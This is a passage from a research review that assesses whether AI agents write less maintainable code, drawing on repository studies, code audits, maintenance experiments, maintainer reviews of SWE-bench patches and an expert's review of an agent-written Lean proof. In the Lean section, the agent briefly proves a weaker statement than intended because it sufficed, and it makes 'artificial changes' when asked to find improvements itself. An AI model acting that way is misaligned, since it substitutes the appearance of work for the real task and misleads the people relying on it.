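The redundancy test looks for new functions that do the same job as existing ones in different words, which tools that match text tend to miss. It has four steps:

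1. A model converts every function already in the repository into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar code gets similar numbers.
2. It does the same for each function the pull request adds, leaving out any that the author only moved or renamed.
3. The test finds the existing function closest to each new one and records how similar the two embeddings are, with 1 as the maximum.
4. The highest of these similarities becomes the score for the whole pull request.

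If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.2 and 0.7, its score is 0.7. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

This is a large relative difference, but similar functions are not necessarily duplicates. Most of the gap is at similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may share little more than a pattern of calls, and the only manual check in the paper covered ten results. The averages are also oddly low, given that each score is the maximum over a whole repository. Perhaps many pull requests scored zero because they added no functions, in which case agents could have a higher average just by adding functions more often. The finding agrees with RepoReuse, in which agents rewrote functions they had already read, but it comes from a single project.

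Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments. It more often labelled comments on people's pull requests as angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised, and comments on agents' pull requests as neutral, joyful or sad. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they miss the redundancy. The data cannot establish this, because a reviewer who notices duplicate code can ask politely for its removal. The comments also came from all the projects, while the redundancy scores came only from crewAI, so the comparison does not show how reviewers responded to the most redundant pull requests.

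### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and used the date the first one appeared in a project as its adoption date. They found 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The median repository had three contributors. For comparison, they chose 1,380 repositories with no sign of Cursor that used the same programming languages and had similar histories of activity.

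Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If complexity rose by 50% in the projects with Cursor and by 10% in similar projects without it, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.1, or an increase of about 36%. These are the estimates, averaged over the months after adoption:

| Measure | Estimated effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
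| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added | +28.6% | yes |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30.3% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |
| Total complexity | +41.6% | yes |

SonarQube is a static-analysis tool, meaning it examines code without running it. The complexity measure is SonarQube's "cognitive complexity", which is related to cyclomatic complexity and is meant to reflect how hard code is to understand.

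The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months, when commits rose by 55% and 14.5% respectively. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that He and colleagues plot.

The way these measures are calculated helps explain this contrast. Lines added are counted afresh each month, whereas warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. A burst of new code in the first month keeps those totals higher until somebody removes it, even if everyone stops using Cursor in the third month. He et al. think some developers probably did stop.

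Growth may explain much of the rest, since larger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity. In a second model, He and colleagues found that the size of the codebase accounted for most of the variation in both totals. Cursor then had no significant effect on warnings and a 9% effect on complexity. That 9% is hard to reconcile with the 41.6% from the first model, which also lists lines of code among its controls. The second model holds the previous month's complexity fixed, so its 9% could build up over time. The paper's discussion section gives a third figure, 25%, so the direction of the effect on complexity is better established than its size.

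The duplication result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. SonarQube usually counts code as duplicated only if at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens match, so it would miss a function that an agent had rewritten in its own way. He and colleagues also saw signs of a modest increase in duplication among the heaviest users of Cursor.

Files in 382 of the 806 repositories suggest that their developers may also have used other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot. Developers in the comparison group may have used such tools too, so the comparison is not between AI and no AI. The data end in August 2025, before the current generation of agents.

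### Two audits of generated programs

Two other teams generated programs themselves and then inspected them. Their results show what code a known system writes, but not which of that code people would have kept.

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) gave five models 90 programming-contest problems and compared the models' code with one human solution to each problem. They used a short prompt and then a longer one with coding standards and a template, and counted "code smells", features that often indicate poor design. The two smells that differed most clearly between people and models were long methods (functions above a length limit) and temporal fields (variables that belong to a whole class although only some of its methods use them).

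| Author | Long methods, short prompt | Long methods, longer prompt | Temporal fields, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | – | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 | 0 |

The models did better than people on one fault and mostly worse on the other, long methods, which are a form of excessive inlining. The comparison is uneven, because the human solutions were all correct and the models' included failed attempts. The larger models' failures were especially likely to contain long methods. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby conclude that detailed prompting does not help, but the longer prompt is a poor test of this because its template included an instruction to put the core logic inside a single method.

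In the second half of the audit, MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, wrote five applications in four versions each, with more features in each version. It often wrote repeated calls to the same external function where a helper would have served. It also divided programs into files without keeping related behaviour together, a pattern the paper calls a "modular mirage". Longer programs had more architectural smells (rank correlation 0.94), which Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby call a law linking volume to declining quality. But the number of smells would grow with length even if the number per line stayed the same. This half of the audit also had no human programs for comparison.

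In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten applications averaging 16,965 lines, including an online shop and a social network. One researcher guided Cursor feature by feature but wrote no code, and the finished programs met an average of 91% of their requirements. The analysis tool CodeScene found 1,305 design issues in them, and another tool, SonarQube, found 3,193.

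The totals differ so much because the tools check for different problems. CodeScene reports problems with whole functions and files, such as duplication and complexity. SonarQube also checks single statements against the conventions of each language and framework. Of its 3,193 issues, 1,900 are specific to a particular technology, and 540 of those are the same warning about unchecked inputs to components in React, a library for building web pages. Kashif and colleagues had already removed 1,612 false alarms. Some of these came from a rule against underscores in class names, although the documentation for WordPress plugins recommends using them.

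The tools also set different limits for the same fault. CodeScene flagged 171 functions as too long and SonarQube flagged three, partly because SonarQube allows 150 lines and is less likely to catch long functions in user-interface code. Only 133 issues appear in both lists, nearly all of them about complexity. The study did not include human-written applications of the same kind, so little can be concluded about AI from either tool's total.

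The individual examples are more informative. CodeScene's most common finding was duplication, with 383 cases. In a vocabulary app, Cursor wrote separate functions for easy, medium and hard quizzes, and another three to produce the answer options. The six functions have about 150 duplicated lines and 30 unique ones. Here is a simplified Python version of one of them, followed by a function that could replace both the medium and the hard one:

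```python
# as generated, with a near-copy for hard quizzes
def medium_quiz(words):
    random.shuffle(words)
    questions = []
    for w in words[:COUNT]:
        answer = f"{w.chinese} ({w.pinyin})"
        options = medium_options(w, words)
        questions.append(Question(w.english, answer, options))
    return questions

# shared
def quiz(words, make_answer, make_options):
    random.shuffle(words)
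    questions = []
    for w in words[:COUNT]:
        answer = make_answer(w)
        options = make_options(w, words)
        questions.append(Question(w.english, answer, options))
    return questions
```

The caller passes in the two steps that differ, so the shared function needs none of the on/off switches that Metz warns about. A new difficulty level would need two small functions rather than another copy of the loop.

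### GitClear's figures

GitClear sells software that measures developers' work, and journalists often quote its research on AI and code quality. Its chief executive, Harding (2024), analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. GitClear's next report, *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covered 211 million. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, copied and pasted lines rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved lines fell from 25% to less than 10%. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring because programmers usually have to move existing code to turn it into a shared function.

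LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the latest figures, from research by the software companies GitClear and GitKraken on 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose 81% and moved code fell 70% compared with the time before AI. Five consecutive repeated lines, excluding trivial ones, count as duplication. This threshold is lower than SonarQube's, but both would miss a function rewritten in different words.

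GitClear's figures for duplication vary widely. The page for its 2025 report gives "4x more code cloning", and LeadDev's coverage of that report describes an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks during 2024. Both are much larger than a rise of 81% by 2026, so the figures probably use different counts or starting points.

The share of moved code could also have fallen because developers now change more lines overall. If they used to move 25 of 100 changed lines and now move 25 of 250, the share drops from 25% to 10% even though they refactor as much as before. The rise in the share of copied lines is stronger evidence, because changing more lines would not by itself raise that share.

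None of these trends is a comparison of AI-written code with human code. In the 2026 data, about a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and only the AI-assisted ones had changed, their duplication rate would have had to rise to more than four times the old level to raise the overall rate by 81%. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that AI-assisted commits are larger, that developers leave many of them unmarked, or that human habits changed too. Huang and colleagues' results make a rise in redundancy plausible, but He and colleagues, who had a comparison group, found no significant change in copied lines. Bill Harding told LeadDev that the growth in duplication had slowed.

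### Favourable results

Some comparisons favour AI-written code. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby discuss earlier research in which models' solutions to programming problems had fewer SonarQube issues than human solutions and would take less time to fix. They object that such totals mix formatting faults with structural ones, and SonarQube's long list of framework rules in the Cursor projects supports their objection. Kashif and colleagues cite a large comparison by Cotroneo and others in which models' code was simpler than people's but more repetitive. Code can be both simple and repetitive because copying a short function ten times adds repetition without creating any complex functions.

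GitHub reported that, in a randomised trial, code written with Copilot was significantly more readable, maintainable and concise. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by who chose to use the tool, but GitHub sells Copilot and so has an interest in the result.

Developers' own impressions are mixed. The newsletter Engineering Enablement reports figures from more than 500 companies for the first two quarters of 2026. The score for how easy code is to understand and modify rose by 3.8%, while developers' confidence that their changes would not break anything fell by 6.1%. These two measures had usually moved together. The figures do not separate AI-written code from other code.

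### Why repository data cannot settle the cause

Projects that adopt an AI tool differ from those that do not. A team might start using Cursor just as it begins a large new feature, which would raise complexity even without Cursor. He et al. matched projects on their past activity and found no significant difference in trends before adoption, but neither step can account for a team's plans. The same problem affects GitClear's comparison of individual developers, which found that heavy users of AI produced at least four times as much lasting code as non-users. GitClear says this partly reflects who uses AI most.

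Agents and maintainers may also do different kinds of work. If maintainers give agents new features and do the clean-up themselves, agents' changes will contain more new functions and fewer deletions, however well the agents write code. SlopCodeBench has a similar weakness because it compares new agent programs with long-maintained human projects.

Researchers often have to guess whether AI wrote the code. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) searched a year of commits in 3,533 repositories for signs such as a known AI agent as the author or a line crediting one as co-author. This method misses AI-written code that a person commits without crediting the AI. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, Cursor put almost no such marks on code written in its editor before February 2026. Outdated repository addresses can also distort the counts. The old address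 of one package, a small nine-year-old utility, now redirects to an unrelated blockchain project, and the survey would have attributed that project's 273 signs of AI to the utility if it had not checked for this.

When unlabelled AI code is counted as human, the measured difference between the two tends to shrink. Suppose 20% of AI-written lines and 10% of human-written lines are duplicates, but AI wrote 40% of the lines labelled human. Then 14% of the lines labelled human will be duplicates, and the measured gap will be 6 points instead of 10. A small measured difference is therefore weak evidence that AI and human code are alike.

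None of these studies compares the same change made both with and without AI in the same project. The records contain only the version that somebody wrote, so researchers have to estimate the other version from different projects or pull requests.

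## Experiments in which someone else has to change the code

An experiment can have a person and an AI system each write code for the same task, then use each version as the starting point for the same follow-up task. If the follow-up fails more often or takes longer on one version, that is direct evidence that the version is harder to maintain. Complexity scores and counts of duplicated code are only proxies for maintainability.

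### Replacing human functions with an agent's

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues introduce CodeThread, a method for building such pairs from existing benchmarks. Each benchmark task has a real software project, an issue to resolve and a set of tests. CodeThread deletes the bodies of functions that the issue concerns and keeps their headers. An agent writes new bodies from a description of what each function should do. An agent then receives the original issue and tries to resolve it. The conditions are named after who does each step, human or agent:

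- HH: the project's developers wrote the functions and resolved the issue. This is the real history and serves as a reference.
- HA: the developers wrote the functions, and an agent resolves the issue.
- AA: an agent writes the functions, and the same model resolves the issue.

HA and AA use the same issue, tests and model, so a consistent difference between them should come from who wrote the inherited functions. Patel and colleagues left out the remaining combination, in which a person builds on an agent's code, because they would have had to recruit many developers.

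Before the second step, CodeThread keeps only those of the agent's functions that pass every test the original functions pass, so that the project still works as before. They must also fail every test that a solution to the issue should fix, because otherwise the agent would have resolved the issue before receiving it. When the issue is a bug, the remaining versions therefore fail the same tests as the buggy original.

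Patel and colleagues write that the filter keeps a large majority of the tasks, but their full results cover only 704 of the 1,377 tasks for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5. The missing tasks could bias the comparison in either direction, because the filter removes some of the agents' worst code (functions that break existing tests) and some of their best (functions that already resolve the issue).

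### How much worse agents did on agents' code

These figures are the percentage of issues resolved for AA minus the percentage for HA, on tasks that passed the filter for all four models. Most of the task counts follow from the percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
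| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents usually did worse on agents' code, with an average drop of about 5.5 points over all these pairs. The exceptions amount to one or two tasks each. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench and GPT-5's gain on SWE-Bench Multilingual are one task each, and GPT-5's gain on SWE-Bench Pro is two tasks out of 259. But GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is also only two tasks, so nearly all the evidence comes from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

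Each agent tried each task once per condition, and its result could vary between attempts, so some disagreements between HA and AA would occur by chance. The full results contain 454 disagreements in roughly 2,500 pairs. If authorship made no difference, about half would have favoured each side, but 292 favoured the human code and 162 the agent's. That split is too uneven to be due to chance, although chance probably explains many of the individual disagreements.

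The average drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring. We would expect a larger drop for refactoring if agents' code were badly structured, because refactoring changes the structure itself. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on them when it started from agents' code.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predict which version the agent succeeds on when it succeeds on only one. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 disagreements and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human code, holding the other features fixed.

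Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. If the human code wins 60 disagreements out of 100, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1.83 would raise them from 1.5 to about 2.75, or about 73 wins out of 100. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
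|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the agent's functions | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity in the agent's functions | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume in the agent's functions | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More lines in the agent's functions | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Larger follow-on edit on the agent's code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
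| Easier task, judged by the other models' results | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

None of the four measures of size and complexity in the inherited functions, including Halstead volume (which counts operators and the values they act on), predicted which version would succeed. But their intervals are wide. The data are compatible with extra cyclomatic complexity cutting the odds of success nearly in half or raising them by 61%, so the regression doesn't rule out an effect.

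The clearest code-level predictor was a change in how the agent's functions check their inputs or handle errors. A language model labeled these changes by comparing the agent's functions with the originals. A human auditor who saw the model's label first agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases, and a second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. The result for larger follow-on edits is weaker because its interval only just excludes 1, and with twelve features in the regression, one borderline result could easily be chance. A large edit may also be a sign that the agent was already struggling.

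All the features together predict little. The regression's McFadden R² was 0.069, on a scale from 0 (the features do not improve the prediction) to 1 (the prediction is perfect).

### A changed function behind an unchanged header

Patel and colleagues also asked a language model whether differences in the agent's functions had caused the later failures. They examined 262 cases in which only the human code led to success and the agent's functions differed from the originals in more than style. The difference survived the follow-on edit in 86% of these cases, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%) and judged the failure unrelated in 195.

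One of the traced failures involves `clusterManagerMoveSlot`, a C function that moves a block of data between machines in a cluster. In outline, and in Python for readability, the two versions handle a failed call like this:

```python
# developers' version
if not ok:
    return 0

# agent's version
if not ok:
    if has_known_keyword(error):
        print(error)      # then carries on
    else:
        return 0
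```

The original returns 0 to its caller when the move fails. The agent's version prints certain errors and continues without reporting them to the caller. The existing tests did not catch this. When the agent later worked on the follow-on issue, it left this code in place, and a test for the issue failed.

The header is the same in both versions, but callers also rely on the return value, so the agent had changed the interface. The extra branch adds a little to the function's complexity, but a harmless branch would add just as much.

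### When the inherited code already fails tests

The failure in `clusterManagerMoveSlot` is closer to an undetected bug than to poor design. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tried to separate these two kinds of problem. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Hidden tests check each change. The developers' versions pass all of them in sequence, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

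Across five coding systems and two models, agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). This is almost the same as the average drop in CodeThread. In one case, the code an agent wrote for its first task split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic in its next task and failed, though it succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code.

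Two-thirds of the starting points that agents had made for themselves already failed some earlier test. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed every earlier test and did not already solve the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from inherited test failures, and that agents should make sure earlier behaviour still works before they finish a change.

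This is hard to reconcile with CodeThread, which still found a drop even though its filter also requires the agent's code to pass the earlier tests and leave the next issue unsolved. Test coverage may explain the difference. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites old functions whose exact behaviour the rest of the project may rely on, and the existing tests check only part of that behaviour. In SWE-Maintain, the agent adds a specified change, and the hidden tests check that change directly. CodeThread's filter would then let more hidden faults through. This cannot be the whole explanation, because only about a fifth of the failures were traced to a difference in the agent's functions.

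SWE-Maintain is also a mild test of structure. The developers' median change was 17 lines in one file. A change that small gives an agent little chance to organise a program badly, and it means that most of the code an agent inherited was still written by humans.

### Human developers who inherit the code

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that human developers make 88.6% of the modifications to code that agents wrote under human supervision, and 85.7% of those to code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent. The true shares are probably lower, since some people commit AI-written changes without labelling them. Even so, the combination that CodeThread left out, people changing agents' code, appears to be the usual one.

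*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI assistants. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without using AI.

The median completion time was 136 minutes for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.56), with an interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code, as scored by CodeScene, did not differ significantly either. (Borg works for CodeScene.)

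This is weak evidence that AI assistance makes no difference. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 participants in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and anyone who gave up because the code was hard to follow is missing from the results.

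Borg and colleagues randomised which code each person inherited, but not who wrote the original code with AI. They assigned AI to people who preferred to use it, and that group included more Java beginners. If beginners write code that is harder to extend, the comparison makes AI assistance look worse than it is.

The trial also used older tools. Participants worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The trial therefore tested code that developers wrote with AI help, but much of the code that people now inherit comes from agents that plan, write and test changes themselves.

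Newer experiments have tested whether people understand code they produced with AI. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 participants write one Java method alone and another with a language model. The participants then looked for planted faults in both methods and in a third they had never seen. They took an estimated 32.5 seconds per fault in the method they wrote alone, 41.6 seconds in the one they produced with the model and 87.2 seconds in the unfamiliar one.

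A model had also written two of the three methods used as unfamiliar code, so having worked on a solution before seems to matter much more than whether a model wrote it. One participant told Oertel and colleagues that human-written code was easier to understand, but the unfamiliar method the participant cited as an example was also generated. The experiment did not compare human-written and AI-written versions of the same unfamiliar method, so it cannot show whether a stranger finds AI-written code harder.

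*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game and then had to extend it without an agent. Half built the game with a coding agent and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group started the extension with more accurate code but understood it much less well, and did only slightly better. After adjusting for the accuracy of the first version, the agent group did worse. A developer who takes over someone else's code has even less information, since they have not seen the prompts or watched the program being built.

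### Why the result for complexity says little about abstraction

CodeThread keeps the headers of the deleted functions, so the developers had already decided which functions should exist and what each should take as input and return. An agent could add helpers, but it could not merge those functions or divide the work among them differently. Most of the choice of abstractions was therefore the same in HA and AA, so CodeThread's regression does not show that structure is unimportant.

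The regression also has no measure of duplication or reuse. Its four static measures describe the size and branching of code, as SlopCodeBench's erosion score does. If an agent copies ten lines from a neighbouring function instead of calling it, these measures can capture the slightly longer new function but not the fact that the project now has two copies of the same code.

Many structural faults won't cause a failure within two steps. A duplicate does no harm until somebody changes one copy and misses the other, and an overly specific helper causes no trouble until a second caller needs it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* acknowledges that problems may build up over longer chains. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) proposes a study of how AI-generated code adds to technical debt (the extra work that expedient choices cause later) over a project's releases, but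 has no results yet.

Poor structure may also make a task take more work without making it fail. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, using six repositories, each with a cleaner and a messier version that behave the same. Agents had produced the second version of each, either by tidying a messy repository or by degrading a clean one, for example by inlining helpers and duplicating logic. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis tool used to define "cleaner".

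The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token saving appeared in only 16 of the 27 tasks that involved code differing between the versions, and token use often varied by a factor of two or more between runs of the same task. Tasks that crossed several modules used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code, while tasks centred on one complicated function or class used 1.8% more.

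Two of the tasks suggest why extracting helpers had mixed effects. In Apache Commons BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, two functions, each several hundred lines long, handled every type of instruction. The clean-up replaced each with a short function that calls about ten named helpers. The agent could then search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the clean-up extracted helpers around the main launch logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent then used 8% more input tokens, since it had more methods to look through and the code it needed to change was no simpler.

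## What expert reviewers reject in working code and checked proofs

A duplicated function or an awkward definition can sit in a project for years before it makes a task fail. Experienced reviewers may notice it at once, because they know what the project already contains and what people will probably want to add. Reviewers also have personal tastes and can be inconsistent, so it helps to know how often they would reject good human work.

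### Patches that pass the tests

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

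The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for these issues. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR found a 35-point difference in the unadjusted figures.

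The rejected human patches were mostly close calls, since the maintainers rated the average human patch 90% of the way to acceptable. Some projects may also have raised their standards since the patches were first merged. One reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence against a patch.

Maintainers rejected AI patches mainly because they did not really solve the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, which includes verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because most of the additional passing patches were of poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on quality.

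Poor quality in this sense covers much more than a bad choice of functions. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so they gave little opportunity to choose functions. The study therefore shows that code can pass its tests and still need more work, but not how much of that work concerns structure.

The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate ranged from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so a strict reviewer could account for some of the pytest gap. The models also had only one attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. The maintainers did not count missing tests against the patches, which favoured the models.

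METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a case where this would be wrong, because the tests import a function by a specific name that many valid solutions do not use. When METR checked for such errors, it found a valid patch among the failures for one of 27 issues, and correcting for this hardly changed the results. The newest model in the study is from 2025. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

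### A theorem proved in nine days

When a reviewer reads a formal proof, the kernel has already checked that it is correct, so the reviewer can concentrate on how the author built it. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent describe in detail one such review, of a proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. The theorem concerns sheaves, which attach data to the open regions of a space so that matching local pieces fit together. Each sheaf has cohomology groups, numbered from zero, that describe how its local data combine across the whole space. On the spaces the theorem covers, every group numbered above the space's dimension is zero.

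Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves using only mathlib's definitions, so that the agent, Claude Code, could not make the theorem trivial by inventing convenient ones. They gave it a textbook proof to follow. The proof depends on objects and basic facts that mathlib did not have, so the agent had to write its own definitions and supporting lemmas.

The project went through four stages in 2026:

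1. Between 27 March and 4 April, the agent produced a sorry-free proof of about 5,000 lines. People stepped in often, and Aristotle, another AI prover, supplied some of the lemmas.
2. One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and mathlib, spent a week reviewing it as library code.
3. Over the next two weeks, Claude and Codex worked through a checklist based on the review. They then shortened the code and tidied its names and comments.
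4. The same expert reviewed the result.

The first review found that the proof had the right mathematical structure. Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that an agent could produce such a sophisticated proof from a theorem statement and a textbook argument, and say this was not possible a year earlier. The reviewer questioned whether anyone could build on the proof's 5,000 lines.

### One good definition out of 62

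The reviewer thought the agent had done only one of its 62 definitions properly. That definition, `TopCat.closedIncl`, describes how a closed set sits inside a larger space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open sets, and the agent had probably copied the supporting lemmas from there. The object is a natural one, its name is accurate, and later proofs can use the lemmas without unfolding the definition.

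Several of the other definitions only rename something. `familyMap f` means `Sigma.desc f`, so it saves one character but gives readers another name to learn. Another definition stands for "n is less than the Krull dimension of X", which mathlib's users would write as `n < topologicalKrullDim X`. It also hinders automation, because the tactic `simp` chooses its steps by the form of the goal and can miss an inequality hidden inside a definition.

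The reviewer's worst example was `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`. It is equivalent to `sheafSections`, which mathlib already has, and it has nothing to do with cohomology, filtered colimits or H1. The agent probably chose the name based on where it needed the definition.

A duplicate like this can cause errors as well as confusion. Lean stores certain facts about an object, such as that a construction respects addition, as "instances" and looks them up automatically. If somebody registers an instance for the duplicate, Lean may not match it to the original's instance, even after a proof that the two definitions are equal. Replacing one name with the other can then make the next step fail.

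Another definition, `TopologicalSpace.IrreducibleCloseds.height`, is just mathlib's `Order.height` under a second name. It has a purpose, since it lets people write `Z.height` for the height of a closed set Z. But the agent introduced it with the keyword `def` when it should have used `abbrev`, which tells Lean's automation to look straight through the new name. The same mistake is easier to see with the length of a list:

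```lean
def    size₁ (l : List Nat) : Nat := l.length
abbrev size₂ (l : List Nat) : Nat := l.length

-- fails: simp does not unfold size₁
example (l m : List Nat) : size₁ (l ++ m) = size₁ l + size₁ m := by
  simp

-- works: simp treats size₂ as List.length and applies the library's lemma
example (l m : List Nat) : size₂ (l ++ m) = size₂ l + size₂ m := by
  simp
```

With `def`, mathlib's theorems about height do not apply until a proof unfolds the new name, and the agent's proofs did this every time.

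Some definitions were too specific. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, because the proof needed nothing more general. The idea also applies to sheaves of rings, among other things. Anyone who wants to use it there will have to write a second definition, compare it with the first and transfer every useful theorem, which Ilin and Nugent think can be harder than starting again.

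The reviewer's comments are milder than the count of one in 62 suggests. The reviewer concedes that `height` has some use, and says that another rejected definition is not bad in principle but conflicts with a choice mathlib had already made. So the count is best read as the number of definitions that, by one expert's standards, a library could keep unchanged.

The agent freely created named pieces, but many of them contained almost nothing, so these faults differ from those of an agent that writes everything out in place. In Ousterhout's terms, these pieces are shallow, and a tool that counts helpers or measures function length would probably score them well.

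### What the agent could fix

The two reviews give this comparison:

| | First version | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Confusing names and organisation | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too specific to reuse | Requested changes made, but hardly any others |
| Proofs | Long runs of inline claims | Better, but uneven |
| Interfaces | Proofs kept unfolding definitions | Later files cleaner, interface itself bloated |
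| Definitions | Dozens of narrow or unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |

The agent handled specific requests well. Several of its lemmas were stated only for short exact sequences (a standard way of relating three sheaves) from one particular construction, although they held for all short exact sequences. It removed the extra condition without difficulty. Elsewhere it had set out to prove x = y but settled for "if x = 0 then y = 0" because the next step needed only that. After the review it proved the full equations, even where this required a lot of restructuring. When the reviewer asked it to look for similar improvements itself, it found nothing useful and made a few artificial changes.

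Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no lemmas about it, and the first version of the proof unfolded that definition repeatedly. The reviewer asked for a proper interface. The agent collected everything about cohomology in one file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But it added a lemma to that file whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a few basic properties that imply the rest.

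Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to how easy it is to tell when a task is finished. An agent can check that an old name no longer appears anywhere, or that a theorem now has the requested general form, but it can't check that an interface is useful, because that depends on proofs nobody has written yet.

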